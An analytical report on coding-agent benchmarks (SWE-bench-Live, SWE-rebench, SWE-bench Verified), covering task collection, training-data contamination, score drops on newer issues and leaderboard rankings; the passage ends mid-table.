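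Zhang and colleagues built an agent called RepoLaunch to set up a working environment for every snapshot. It first finds files likely to explain how to install the project, such as the README and the settings for its automatic tests. It uses these to choose a base image, a minimal system with the right version of Python, and starts a container, an isolated environment where it can install software. It then runs commands, reads any errors and tries something else, searching the web if it gets stuck. A second agent runs the tests and sends any failures back. Once the tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the container so that every coding agent later starts from the same state.

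Old snapshots may also be installed with packages that are too new for them. Many projects name a package without giving a version, and Python's installer, pip, then fetches the newest one. Suppose a snapshot from March 2024 lists NumPy, a package for numerical work, without a version. NumPy 2.0 came out that June and removed some names that older code used, so if pip installs it, tests may fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. Zhang and colleagues therefore put a filter between pip and its package index, so that pip finds only versions released no later than the snapshot.

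Users have reported tasks that became invalid over time, according to Microsoft's GitHub page for the project, *SWE-bench-Live*. Microsoft suggests that teams run the gold patch three times on their own machines, drop any task that fails, and calculate the resolved rate from the rest. Two teams may then divide by different numbers of tasks. An agent that resolves 60 tasks scores 20% if all 300 tasks in a subset still work, but 21.4% if only 280 do.

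### Repeated test runs

Once the environment is ready, the collection program runs the tests before and after applying the gold patch, as for the original SWE-bench, and requires at least one fail-to-pass test. Some tests are flaky, meaning they pass or fail at random, so the program repeats the whole procedure several times and keeps only tasks with the same results each time.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RepoLaunch*, describe a newer version of the process that also covers other languages and Windows. It starts with a language model that rejects a task if the tests require something the issue doesn't mention, or if the issue gives away the solution. (The Django username bug would probably fail this check, because Grosse's report includes a working fix.) Few candidates make it to the end:

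| Tasks left after each step | Python, July–August 2025 | Other languages | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,200 | 4,800 | 500 |
| Language model accepts issue and tests | 693 | 1,858 | 298 |
| RepoLaunch builds the project | 528 | 1,515 | 210 |
| RepoLaunch can rerun and read the tests | No separate step | 1,373 | 168 |
| At least one fail-to-pass test | 100 | 612 | 60 |

The last step removes more than half of the tasks that reach it. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to pull requests that have no fail-to-pass test, and they have good evidence. When they ran RepoLaunch on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version, all of which have such tests, 75 of the 82 tasks that reached this step passed it.

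The newer version accepts a build if most tests pass, including those for the project's main functions. This rule seems strict enough. People checked 100 accepted builds and found only two incomplete ones, both of which a later step had caught.

The benchmark also favours projects that are easy for an AI agent to install. Each command gets 30 minutes, and running out of time or memory caused 61% of the failed builds in C and C++. Some other projects failed because they needed a database server or a key to an outside service. In a test on 90 repositories, removing the limits on time and computing power raised the share of successful builds from 78% to 84%. Adding a file-editing tool and switching from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 97%, but SWE-bench-Live can't use the tool because the benchmark has to leave a project's bugs in place. The choice of projects therefore depends partly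 on the model that installs them, and a later batch could contain more demanding projects simply because a better model built it.

### Did the monthly updates continue?

The homepage of SWE-bench-Live (2025) announces monthly updates, and the benchmark did grow quickly at first:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | First release, with 1,319 Python tasks from 93 repositories |
| June 2025 | 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories |
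| July 2025 | A 500-task subset called "Verified" |
| September 2025 | New tasks up to August 2025, and a plan to add 50 a month |
| January 2026 | MultiLang, a set of tasks in other languages |
| March 2026 | A set of tasks specific to Windows |

By the time of the version published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Zhang and colleagues counted 1,890 tasks from 223 repositories.

On 17 September 2025, Microsoft announced a plan to add 50 new Python tasks to SWE-bench-Live each month. In March 2026, however, the benchmark's listing on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still showed that the Python set was last updated on 18 September 2025. The set had therefore gone about half a year without the planned additions.

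Meanwhile, Li and colleagues were working on the other sets, MultiLang and Windows. MultiLang has 612 tasks from 303 repositories, in C and C++, C#, Java, Go, Rust, and JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks come from July to August 2025 and March to April 2026. The Windows set has 60 tasks, from issues opened in 2025. The end of the paper gives 431 tasks for MultiLang and 50 for Windows, apparently left over from an earlier version. With the 1,890 Python tasks, the total is about 2,560. SWE-bench-Live has kept growing, but in batches with long gaps between them.

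Microsoft froze two of SWE-bench-Live's Python subsets to keep leaderboard comparisons fair and costs manageable. The Lite subset has 300 tasks, 50 for each month from October 2024 to March 2025. The "Verified" subset has 500 tasks from July 2024 to April 2025. Its name is misleading for anyone who knows SWE-bench Verified, because Microsoft selected these tasks with a language model instead of having developers review each one.

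### How SWE-rebench does it

SWE-rebench, the live benchmark that several of the studies above used for their newer tasks, comes from the cloud company Nebius. Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 mostly Python repositories. They kept only pull requests that changed both code and tests, changed no more than 15 files, and were linked to exactly one issue, with a text of more than ten characters. About 153,400 candidates remained. The single-issue rule is useful because it should exclude tasks like sympy-18199, where the tests cover three issues and the agent sees one.

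SWE-rebench uses a cheaper method than RepoLaunch to install the software. It groups tasks by project version so that one setup can serve many of them. A language model reads the installation files, writes up to three sets of instructions, and uses the error messages to revise any that fail. SWE-rebench also tested an agent that could explore freely, which sometimes did better but cost much more. The cheaper method got at least one task working in 31% of the repositories. After a successful installation, SWE-rebench records the exact version of every package. The tests then have to fail before the gold patch and pass after it, as in SWE-bench-Live.

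The first benchmark built this way had 294 tasks from 169 repositories. SWE-rebench differs from SWE-bench-Live most in how models are tested. Anyone can submit results to SWE-bench-Live, using any scaffold. The Nebius team runs all SWE-rebench tests itself and gives every model the same simple scaffold, the same prompts and at most 128,000 tokens of context. This makes the models easier to compare, though the scaffold may still suit some models better than others.

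Each model attempts every task five times. The leaderboard gives the average resolved rate, pass@5 and a standard error, which shows how much the score varies from run to run. It doesn't show how much the score would change with other tasks, and that uncertainty is often larger. The February 2026 set on the leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026) has only 57 tasks. For a model that resolves 60% of them, the standard error from the choice of tasks is roughly:

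√(0.6 × 0.4 / 57) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

The standard errors on that leaderboard are all below 3 points. Running the same 57 tasks five times makes the score on those tasks more precise, but gives little information about how agents will score on the next 57.

In February 2026 the team also removed a worked example from the prompt and dropped the 80-step limit, because newer models no longer needed either. Scores from before and after that month therefore come from slightly different tests. The leaderboard now also includes finished products such as Claude Code and Codex, which use their own scaffolds, and highlights them in orange. The team switched off web search in Claude Code and Codex so that they couldn't look up the published fix. Junie, another coding product, had no such switch, so the team checked by hand that it hadn't relied on outside searches.

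SWE-rebench had more regular updates than SWE-bench-Live's Python set, at least until early 2026. AI-Radar's news report *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes a batch of 110 tasks from March to May 2026 and a move from small monthly updates to larger, less frequent ones. Nebius' dataset page *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (June 2026) lists 860 Python tasks in total.

### Recent, live and post-cutoff

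A recent task in a live benchmark can still predate the training cutoff of the model being tested. Nebius describes its tasks as collected "after model training cutoffs", but that can't be true for every model, since models released later can have later cutoffs.

The first release of SWE-bench-Live already had this problem. Its issues date from January 2024 to April 2025, and Zhang and colleagues tested four models on them. OpenAI gives the training cutoffs of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as October 2023 and June 2024, and Anthropic says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data runs to November 2024. There is no comparably clear date for the fourth model, DeepSeek V3. Since the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the months, it's possible to estimate how many were post-cutoff:

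| Model | Training cutoff | Post-cutoff share of all 1,319 tasks | Post-cutoff tasks in Lite (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | All | 300 |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | About two-thirds | 300 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | November 2024 | About a third | About 200 |

An issue opened and fixed in September 2024 is later than the training cutoffs of both OpenAI models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have trained on the fix. Claude also produced the best result on the full set. Exposure may not have helped it, but the benchmark's start date doesn't rule that out. Zhang and colleagues could have avoided this doubt by comparing the models only on the roughly 400 tasks from December 2024 onwards, which were new to all three models in the table.

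Tasks also go out of date as models with later training cutoffs are released. When Microsoft added results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 in December 2025, it warned that Claude might have seen the answers because the model's training cutoff was July 2025. Every task in the frozen Lite and "Verified" subsets is older than that. Of the 1,890 Python tasks, only about 50, all from August 2025, came after Claude's cutoff. As of March 2026, the Python set had no post-cutoff tasks for any model with a cutoff after August 2025.

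A frozen subset of a live benchmark is a static benchmark. Microsoft's subset was newer than SWE-bench Verified when Microsoft chose it, and it still draws on many more repositories, but later models' training data can include its tasks, just as it can include Verified's. Microsoft's evaluation program lets users choose a first and last month, so a tester who knows a model's training cutoff can select newer tasks from the full set, if there are any.

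Publishing the tasks may make them age faster, because it puts each issue, fix and working environment in one place. Developers may also collect the same pull requests themselves. According to Li and colleagues, the developers of the model GLM-5 used RepoLaunch to create tasks for both training and testing.

SWE-rebench marks results in red if they include tasks from before the model's release. The rule is easy to apply because release dates are public, whereas developers don't always publish training cutoffs. It is also cautious, since a red mark means only that the model could have seen some of the tasks in training. For example, the tested version of GPT-5.4 is dated 5 March 2026, so its result on the February tasks should be red, although its training data may well end before any of them.

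Readers can also change the dates on the leaderboard to exclude older tasks, but this leaves a smaller sample. If they include only tasks from after the release of a very new model, they may have a few dozen or none.

### What is lost without human review

Test runs show that the gold patch works, but not that other correct patches would pass. The Pylint task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation` would get through these runs, because its tests consistently fail before the fix and pass after it. Someone has to compare the issue with the tests to notice that the function's name isn't in the issue.

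The problem may be worse in languages that need compiling, where one call to a missing function can prevent the whole project from building. Li and colleagues accept tests that couldn't run before the gold patch as fail-to-pass tests. This is reasonable, since such a test can still check whether a feature works. But if an agent gives the feature a different name, the test would fail, along with any unrelated tests in the same build.

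Both teams use language models in place of human reviewers. Badertdinov and colleagues trained one on the labels that developers had given for SWE-bench Verified, then tested it on 413 labels that they had held back. It was right about issue clarity 79% of the time and about test correctness 67% of the time. These figures look less impressive next to a program that ignores the task and always gives the more common answer:

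| Question | Model's accuracy | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the issue clear? | 79% | 80% (329 of 413) |
| Do the tests check the fix fairly? | 67% | 56% (233 of 413) |
| Would the fix take more than an hour? | 81% | 76% (313 of 413) |

On issue clarity, the trained model does no better overall than a program that always calls issues clear, although it does find some unclear issues, which that program never would. The model has real skill at judging the tests, but it still gets a third of them wrong.

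Suppose that 440 of 1,000 candidate tasks have unfair tests, which is close to the proportion in the held-back labels, and that the model correctly classifies 67% of both the fair and the unfair tasks. It would reject 295 of the unfair tasks and keep 145. It would also reject 185 of the 560 fair tasks and keep 375. Of the 520 tasks kept, 28% would still have unfair tests, down from 44%, so the filter helps, but not nearly enough to replace a careful reading.

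Some of the model's errors may come from problems in the human labels. The developers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified often disagreed, especially about whether an issue was clear, so no program could match all of their labels. They also missed many faulty tests, and automatic checks trained on their review can miss the same kinds of faults.

Microsoft's filter seems to do better, though its precision isn't directly comparable with SWE-rebench's accuracy. Li and colleagues cite a precision of 92% against the human labels, which presumably means that people had accepted 92% of the tasks the filter kept. A filter can reach high precision by rejecting anything doubtful, including many good tasks, which may be sensible for a benchmark with plenty of candidates. But the 1,319 tasks in the first release of SWE-bench-Live had gone through only the test runs, not this filter.

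Unfair tasks lower a model's score whether or not it has seen them before. The SWE-rebench team acknowledges that some of its tasks may be unsolvable or poorly described, and that its scores may be lower than those on SWE-bench Verified as a result. Since February 2026, the team has supplied, for some tasks, the names and descriptions of functions that the tests call directly. With that help, an agent would know to write `get_annotation`. This is an easy fix for tests that depend on specific function names, though it also reveals a little about how humans solved the problem.

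The three benchmarks now compare as follows:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live | SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date range | Up to 2023, half from 2020 or earlier | Python: January 2024 to August 2025. Other languages: mid-2025 and spring 2026. Windows: 2025 | Batches up to May 2026 |
| Tasks | 500 | 1,890 Python, 612 in other languages, 60 for Windows | 860 Python |
| Repositories | 12 | 223 Python, 303 in other languages | 169 in the first version |
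| Checking | Three developers read each task | Repeated test runs, plus a language model for later tasks | Test runs and automatic quality labels |
| Scaffold | Any, but the default leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent | Any | One for all models, with outside products marked |

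## Why scores fall on newer and unfamiliar issues

In 2025 the same agent resolved 43.20% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. Larger fixes and the lack of human review in SWE-bench-Live probably explain more of the gap than memorisation does, though models are also less likely to have memorised fixes for its newer issues.

### New in time and new in kind

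A task can be new to a model in two ways. It is new in time if it is a post-cutoff task, so the model can't have trained on the fix. It is new in kind if there is a distribution shift, such as a different repository, programming language or size of fix. Either can happen without the other. Here are four examples for a model with a training cutoff of January 2025, taking SWE-bench Verified as the familiar kind:

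| | Similar to Verified | Different from Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the cutoff | The Django username bug from 2019 | A ten-file fix to a Go project in 2019 |
| Fixed after the cutoff | A two-line Django bug, reported and fixed in March 2025 | A ten-file fix to a Go project, reported and made in March 2025 |

If a model does worse on new Django bugs than on equally hard old ones, memory may have helped it with the old ones. If it does worse on new Go bugs than on new Django bugs, memory of the fixes can't be the reason, because it hasn't seen the fixes for either. It may be weaker at Go, or the Go bugs may be harder to fix.

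New Django issues test whether a model can fix bugs that nobody has fixed before, but success on them is weak evidence that the model can fix bugs in unfamiliar code, such as a company's own Go project.

Scores can vary widely with the kind of task. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which extends SWE-rebench to more languages, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 36.11% of 60 Python tasks and 15.00% of 60 Go tasks. The 95% confidence intervals (24% to 48% for Python, 7% to 23% for Go) are close but don't overlap.

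### The drop from 43% to 19%

Recent agents scored above 60% on Verified, but the best result Zhang and colleagues got on SWE-bench-Live was 19.25%, from the OpenHands scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaderboard entries often use many more attempts or steps, so the researchers reran this agent on Verified with the same limit of 60 steps per task, and it resolved 43.20%. Much of the apparent drop therefore came from the settings, but a gap of about 24 points remains.

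They suspected that agents were overfitted to SWE-bench, meaning too closely adapted to its particular tasks. There are at least five possible causes, and each predicts something different:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Memory of old fixes | Success falls after the model's training cutoff |
| Unfamiliar repositories | The agent does better on projects from SWE-bench |
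| Larger fixes | The gap shrinks among fixes of the same size |
| Unreviewed tasks | Scores are also low on unreviewed tasks from the old projects |
| A scaffold tuned to SWE-bench | Scaffolds developed on other tasks lose less |

### Larger fixes and unreviewed tasks

The fixes in SWE-bench-Live are much larger than those in Verified. For Verified, Brand and Denain give an average of 5 changed lines for tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, 14 for tasks of up to an hour, and 50 for tasks of one to four hours. The average weighted by number of tasks is about 13.5 lines, excluding the three longest tasks. The table also includes the full SWE-bench, with figures from *AIOS* (2024).

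| Gold patches | SWE-bench Verified | Full SWE-bench | SWE-bench-Live, first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | Average about 13.5 | Average 32.8 | Average 102.6, median 24 |
| Files changed | One file in 86% of tasks | Average 1.7 | Average 3.3, median 2 |

A few enormous fixes pull up the Live average, but even its median is well above Verified's average.

The agent did much worse on tasks that required larger fixes. On SWE-bench-Live, it resolved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file, but fewer than 10% of those whose fix changed three or more files or more than a hundred lines. It resolved none of the tasks whose fix changed seven or more files.

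A different mix of small and large fixes could produce the whole gap, even if agents had memorized nothing. Suppose an agent resolves 50% of small fixes and 10% of large ones, whatever their age. It would score 44% on a set with 85% small fixes and 20% on a set with 25% small fixes. These numbers are invented to match the real scores, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

Comparing fixes of similar size is a better test. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results of the best Verified submission that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It resolved 63% of all tasks and 79% of those estimated to take under 15 minutes, where the average fix is five lines. If the OpenHands run had the same ratio between these two scores, it would have resolved about 54% of the quick tasks. That is 6 points above the 48% on the smallest Live fixes, while the overall gap is 24 points.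 The two groups don't match exactly, and the Verified tasks are grouped by estimated time rather than fix size, but the comparison suggests that size accounts for a large part of the gap.

The lack of human review could explain much of the rest of the drop. GPT-4o scored twice as high on Verified (33.2%) as on the full SWE-bench (16%), although both sets come from the same repositories and years. Its training data ended before anyone chose the 500 Verified tasks, so their selection can't have increased its exposure to them. The remaining difference is the review, which removed unfair tasks and left tasks that need smaller fixes.

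If Claude's score fell by the same proportion, its 43.20% on Verified would become about 21% on a less selected set, close to its 19.25% on SWE-bench-Live. The calculation uses a ratio from another model with other scaffolds, so the close match is partly luck. It also can't separate the effect of the review from the effect of smaller fixes. Still, it shows that a drop of this size can happen on old issues from familiar projects.

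Unreviewed tasks from unfamiliar projects aren't always harder, though. *ChainSWE* (2026) gave seven models sequences of related bugs from several benchmarks. When each bug came with all the earlier ones correctly fixed, the average success rates were:

| Source of the bugs | Sequences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 17 | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench | 6 | 57.4% |
| SWE-bench-Live | 12 | 41.4% |

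Most sequences have three bugs, so the samples are small. But SWE-rebench also collects its tasks automatically from many repositories, and its bugs were the easiest of the three benchmarks, so something more specific to the Live tasks, such as the size of their fixes, must have contributed to their low score.

### Other repositories and other scaffolds

Eight of the 93 repositories in SWE-bench-Live are also in SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues compared the agent's results on the two groups:

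| Tasks from | Tasks | Resolved rate | Average files per repository | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench repositories | 216 | 22.96% | 744 | 223,000 |
| Other repositories | 1,103 | 18.89% | 383 | 68,000 |

They took the higher rate on the SWE-bench repositories as support for overfitting. But the difference is only 4.07 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.2296 × 0.7704 / 216 + 0.1889 × 0.8111 / 1,103) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

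The difference is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of the other repositories to 10 points in favour of those from SWE-bench. (The two rates also combine to 19.6% rather than the reported 19.25%, so a few tasks are missing or counted differently somewhere.)

Familiarity could still have helped by more than the 4-point difference. The agent usually did worse on larger projects, and rarely resolved more than 5% of the tasks in projects with over 500 files. The SWE-bench projects are larger on average, yet the agent did slightly better on them. Knowing the code may have made up for its size, or the fixes in those projects may have been smaller.

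Unfamiliar repositories can't explain most of the gap, because the agent scored 20 points lower than on Verified even on the SWE-bench-Live tasks that come from SWE-bench repositories. However, the two benchmarks draw on these repositories in very different proportions. Pylint and Sphinx supply 96 of the 216 Live tasks from SWE-bench repositories (44%), but only 11% of Verified. Django supplies nearly half of Verified but isn't among the web projects with more than two tasks in SWE-bench-Live, possibly because it keeps its bug reports outside GitHub. If agents find Django especially easy, the shortage of Django tasks would lower the Live score even if the Live issues were no harder or newer.

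There is less evidence that scaffolds explain the drop. They can change scores substantially: in *Continue or Restart?* (2026), the same Qwen3.5 model resolved 47.30% of 7,102 tasks with SWE-agent and 33.24% with OpenHands. But a weak scaffold should lower scores on both benchmarks. A scaffold would widen the gap only if its features suited SWE-bench better than other tasks.

Badertdinov and colleagues warn that developers often tune their scaffolds on SWE-bench, which could well make scores fall on other issues. Zhang and colleagues also tested SWE-agent and Agentless, two scaffolds designed for fixing issues. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-agent resolved 17.67% of SWE-bench-Live's 300-task Lite subset, the same as the more general OpenHands, and Agentless resolved 11.33%. But they reran only OpenHands on Verified, so we don't know whether the specialised scaffolds lost much more than OpenHands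 between the two benchmarks, which would make tuning a likely cause.

### Success did not fall with the date

If memory were an important cause, Claude would probably do better on Live issues from before its training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues grouped the agent's results by the quarter in which users opened the issues, from early 2024 to early 2025. The resolved rate stayed fairly stable, dipping slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and recovering in the next quarter.

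Claude's training cutoff was November 2024, so it could have trained on many of the 2024 fixes but not on those from 2025. Its score recovered in early 2025, when reliance on memorized fixes would be expected to lower it. With roughly 900 tasks from before December 2024 and 400 from later, the comparison would probably have revealed a drop of more than about 5 points.

This is good evidence that Claude got little help from memory on SWE-bench-Live, but weaker evidence about Verified. A fix from summer 2024 had only a few months to spread before Claude's cutoff, while many Verified fixes had years. Claude might remember old Django fixes well but almost nothing about a recent fix in Conan. The quarters also group issues by when they were opened, so some issues from late 2024 may have been fixed after the cutoff.

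*ChainSWE* covers a longer period. It grouped bugs by their age when each model came out:

| Age of the issue at the model's release | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 46.7% |
| 1 to 2 years | 53.2% |
| 2 to 4 years | 56.5% |
| More than 4 years | 65.9% |

We would expect this pattern if models remember older fixes better, but the groups also contain different repositories and sources. The Live tasks, for example, are recent but also unusually hard for other reasons. *Active-SWE* (2026), in which agents look for bugs without an issue report, found no consistent trend by the year developers merged the fix. The two studies' results may differ because their old bugs came from different projects.

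### January against spring on SWE-rebench

Badertdinov and colleagues compared two batches of SWE-rebench tasks, one from January 2025 and one from March and April. They tested 13 models or model settings and reported that only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later batch, resolving 26.7% of tasks, down from 31.1%.

Memory can't explain this drop, because GPT-4.1's training cutoff is June 2024 and so both batches were new to it. The results are more informative when grouped by whether a model could have seen the January tasks:

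| Models | Could have trained on the January tasks? | January | March–April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 |
| Four open models released in 2024 | No | 9.6% | 11.4% | +1.8 |
| Eight settings of models released from March 2025 | Possibly | 11.7% | 12.2% | +0.5 |

The last two rows are simple averages. The older models couldn't have seen either batch, and they did slightly better on the spring tasks, so those tasks may have been a little easier. The newer models improved by about 1.3 points less than the older ones. A small benefit from having seen the January tasks in training would produce this difference, but so could chance.

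GPT-4.1's drop may only reflect luck with a few of the January tasks. The drop is large relative to the published standard errors of about 1 point for each batch, but those don't include the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen. The pass@5 percentages imply that the batches had only 117 and 105 tasks, which gives the difference a standard error of up to 6 points. The SWE-rebench scores for GPT-4.1 and the other models can at most rule out a large fall over a few months.

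### A design that would isolate contamination

A better design would compare tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff, drawn from the same repositories and similar in difficulty. It would also test at least two models with different cutoffs, to check whether the later tasks are simply harder. The SWE-rebench table comes close to this design.

Suppose an early model has a cutoff of June 2024 and a late model has a cutoff of June 2025. Both try tasks from the following 12 months of 2024–25, which only the late model could have seen, and from 2025–26, which are new to both. The scores here are invented:

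| Model | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 47% | 3 points |
| Late | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

The early model's drop of 3 points can't come from memory, so the second set is probably harder. Subtracting it from the late model's drop gives the estimate:

score inflation = (70 − 62) − (50 − 47) = 5 points

Without exposure, the late model would have resolved about 65% of the first set instead of 70%. This assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is less likely if one model is much more capable, so the comparison works best with models of similar ability. Adding a third or fourth model would also help, because a drop caused by memory should come after each model's own cutoff.

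Existing data often don't allow a comparison between models that could have seen a benchmark's questions in training and models that could not. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model had a training cutoff late enough to have seen the questions, which left no unexposed models to compare. A stable effect appeared only with a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

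Even the ideal design measures more than memory of the fixes. Projects rename files and reorganise code after a model's cutoff, so the model's general knowledge of them also becomes less useful. Using issues from just a few months on either side of the cutoff would reduce this problem, but fixes made just before the cutoff would have had little time to spread.

### The closest studies from 2026

In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) collected 534 crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that developers had fixed between June 2024 and December 2025. They compared bugs fixed before and after the end of January 2025, the training cutoff of both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the bugs come from one project. The two groups cover mostly the same parts of the kernel, and their fixes are similar in size.

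Besides checking whether a patch stopped the crash, they had a language model judge whether it matched the developers' fix in structure and logic. The percentages imply 218 bugs in the earlier group and 316 in the later one:

| Result, averaged over several runs | Fixed by January 2025 | Fixed later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini stops the crash | 77.84% | 72.85% | 5.0 points |
| Gemini's patch also matches the developers' | 16.74% | 13.64% | 3.1 points |
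| Claude stops the crash | 67.85% | 61.81% | 6.0 points |
| Claude's patch also matches the developers' | 13.30% | 11.29% | 2.0 points |

All four differences are in the direction we would expect if the models remembered the earlier bugs. But with this many bugs, the standard error of the difference in crash rates could be about 4 points, so each result could be due to chance. The two models' similar drops don't show that memory was the cause, because both models tried the same bugs and the later ones may have been harder. The abstract's figure of "up to 25%" is a relative difference between Gemini's rates of matching patches with ten attempts, which were 26% on the later bugs and 33% on the earlier ones.

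The study also did not test a model trained only on data from before June 2024. If such a model showed the same 5-point drop, that would mean the later bugs are harder. If it showed no drop, memorization would be a much better explanation.

*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) also tested models on issues from only one project, LLVM, a set of tools for turning source code into programs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on issues that developers had fixed after the models' release than on the full set of recent issues. But fewer of the later issues were of medium or high difficulty, which could hide a benefit from remembering older fixes. Experts also rejected all the patches the models produced with mini-SWE-agent that passed the tests, so passing was a poor measure of success.

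*PROBE* (2026) used a stricter test for agents that look for bugs themselves. It compared bugs within the same repository and found no evidence that any model was more likely to find those that developers had fixed earlier. But the test can detect memorization only if a model's training cutoff falls within the period the bugs cover, and several models had no published cutoff.

### Old tasks whose fixes have disappeared

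Wu and colleagues found a way to look for contamination within Verified. AI developers often train models on recent copies of repositories. If a project has since replaced the code from an old fix, those copies no longer contain it. So even a task from 2018 may be unfamiliar to a model.

They first tested whether a model seemed to know each repository, by asking it to complete rare pieces of code that occur several times there. They then looked for each gold patch in the last version of the repository before the model's cutoff. If they couldn't find closely matching code, they put the corresponding later code into the old snapshot and ran the tests. If the tests passed, they counted the fix as still present. They classed the other tasks as clean. For the best submission with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were:

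| Estimated time to fix | All Verified tasks | Clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 154 of 194 (79%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 152 of 261 (58%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 9 of 42 (21%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 316 of 500 (63%) | 83 of 154 (54%) |

The overall gap is 9 points, but the clean set has a larger share of long tasks. If it had the same mix of difficulties as Verified, Claude would have resolved about 57% of it, so the gap would be about 6 points. The margin of error is also about 6 points.

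The 6-point estimate of score inflation could be too high or too low. Code that developers later replaced may already have been harder to understand, which would exaggerate the effect of memory. Claude may also have seen the missing fixes in older copies or online discussions, so some tasks counted as clean may not be, which would make the estimate too low. If the estimate is roughly right and also applies to the OpenHands run, memory accounts for about a quarter of the 24-point gap between Verified and SWE-bench-Live.

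Wu and colleagues also conclude that newer models depend less on contamination, because the relative drop on clean tasks shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for the newer Doubao-Seed. Part of that difference arises because GPT-4's drop is divided by a much lower score. In percentage points, the drop rose from 9.5 for GPT-4 to 13.9 for GPT-4o, then fell to 9.3 for Claude 3.7, 7.4 for GPT-5 and 4.1 for Doubao-Seed, a far less steep decline than in the relative figures.

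*LeakScale* (2026) avoided the problem of difficulty by training one copy of a model on half of a set of new tasks and another copy on the other half, so each half could serve as a comparison for the other. Training on the tasks raised scores in all four combinations of model and subject. But the tasks were specially built multiple-choice questions and, as in the experiment with Qwen2.5, the training was deliberate, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to coding agents.

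For Verified, the before-and-after design would need many new tasks. With resolved rates around 60%, clearly detecting an inflation of 5 points would take about 1,500 tasks in each period, or perhaps half as many because models tend to fail the same tasks. The eight SWE-bench repositories supplied only 216 tasks to SWE-bench-Live in 16 months, and at that rate even 750 would take more than four years. Other projects could supply them sooner, but the estimate would then apply to those projects rather than the ones in Verified.

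## How rankings change between the benchmarks

A model can score much lower on a live benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified and still keep its rank among other models. If every model lost 20 points, for example, the ranking would stay the same. For anyone choosing between two models, the ranking matters more than the size of the scores.

Verified and the live benchmarks rank models in a similar order when the models differ widely in ability. Their rankings of the leading models of 2026 differ much more, but most of that difference could be due to chance, because these models' scores are close and each monthly set has only a few dozen tasks.

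### Seven open models in 2025

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on Verified and on their SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025, five times each:

| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench | Place on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 2, 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 3, 4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 4, 3 |
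| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 5, 5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 6, 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 7, 7 |

DeepSeek-V3-0324 lost almost half its score but only one place. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two places, the formula is:

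rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Four models moved by one place, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/336, or about 0.93.

Even the two swaps may be due to chance. The swapped models' scores differ by only 0.6 and 1.0 points on SWE-rebench, and the standard errors from repeated runs alone are as high as 1.7 points. When ranked by pass@5 instead, the seven models are in the same order on both benchmarks.

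The Verified scores could still be inflated even though the order changed little. The best model scored eight times as high as the worst, so memory would have had to help some models far more than others to change the order much. The newer DeepSeek model lost 5 points more than the older one. This might reflect greater exposure to Verified, but with about 105 tasks, it might also be chance.

Wu and colleagues reached a similar view by studying tasks whose fixes had disappeared from later code. Models with higher reported scores lost a smaller share of their score on the clean tasks, and Wu and colleagues conclude that Verified still reflects genuine progress. That seems right for progress between generations of models. But the losses ranged from about 4 to 14 points, so two models a few points apart could swap ranks.

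Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested on SWE-bench-Live in 2025, and it was also far ahead of GPT-4o on Verified.

### A few tasks apart at the top of Verified

Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, ran most of its Verified entries in mini-SWE-agent. On 1 September 2026 its top three were:

| Model | Resolved rate | Tasks resolved | Tasks failed |
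|---|---|---|---|
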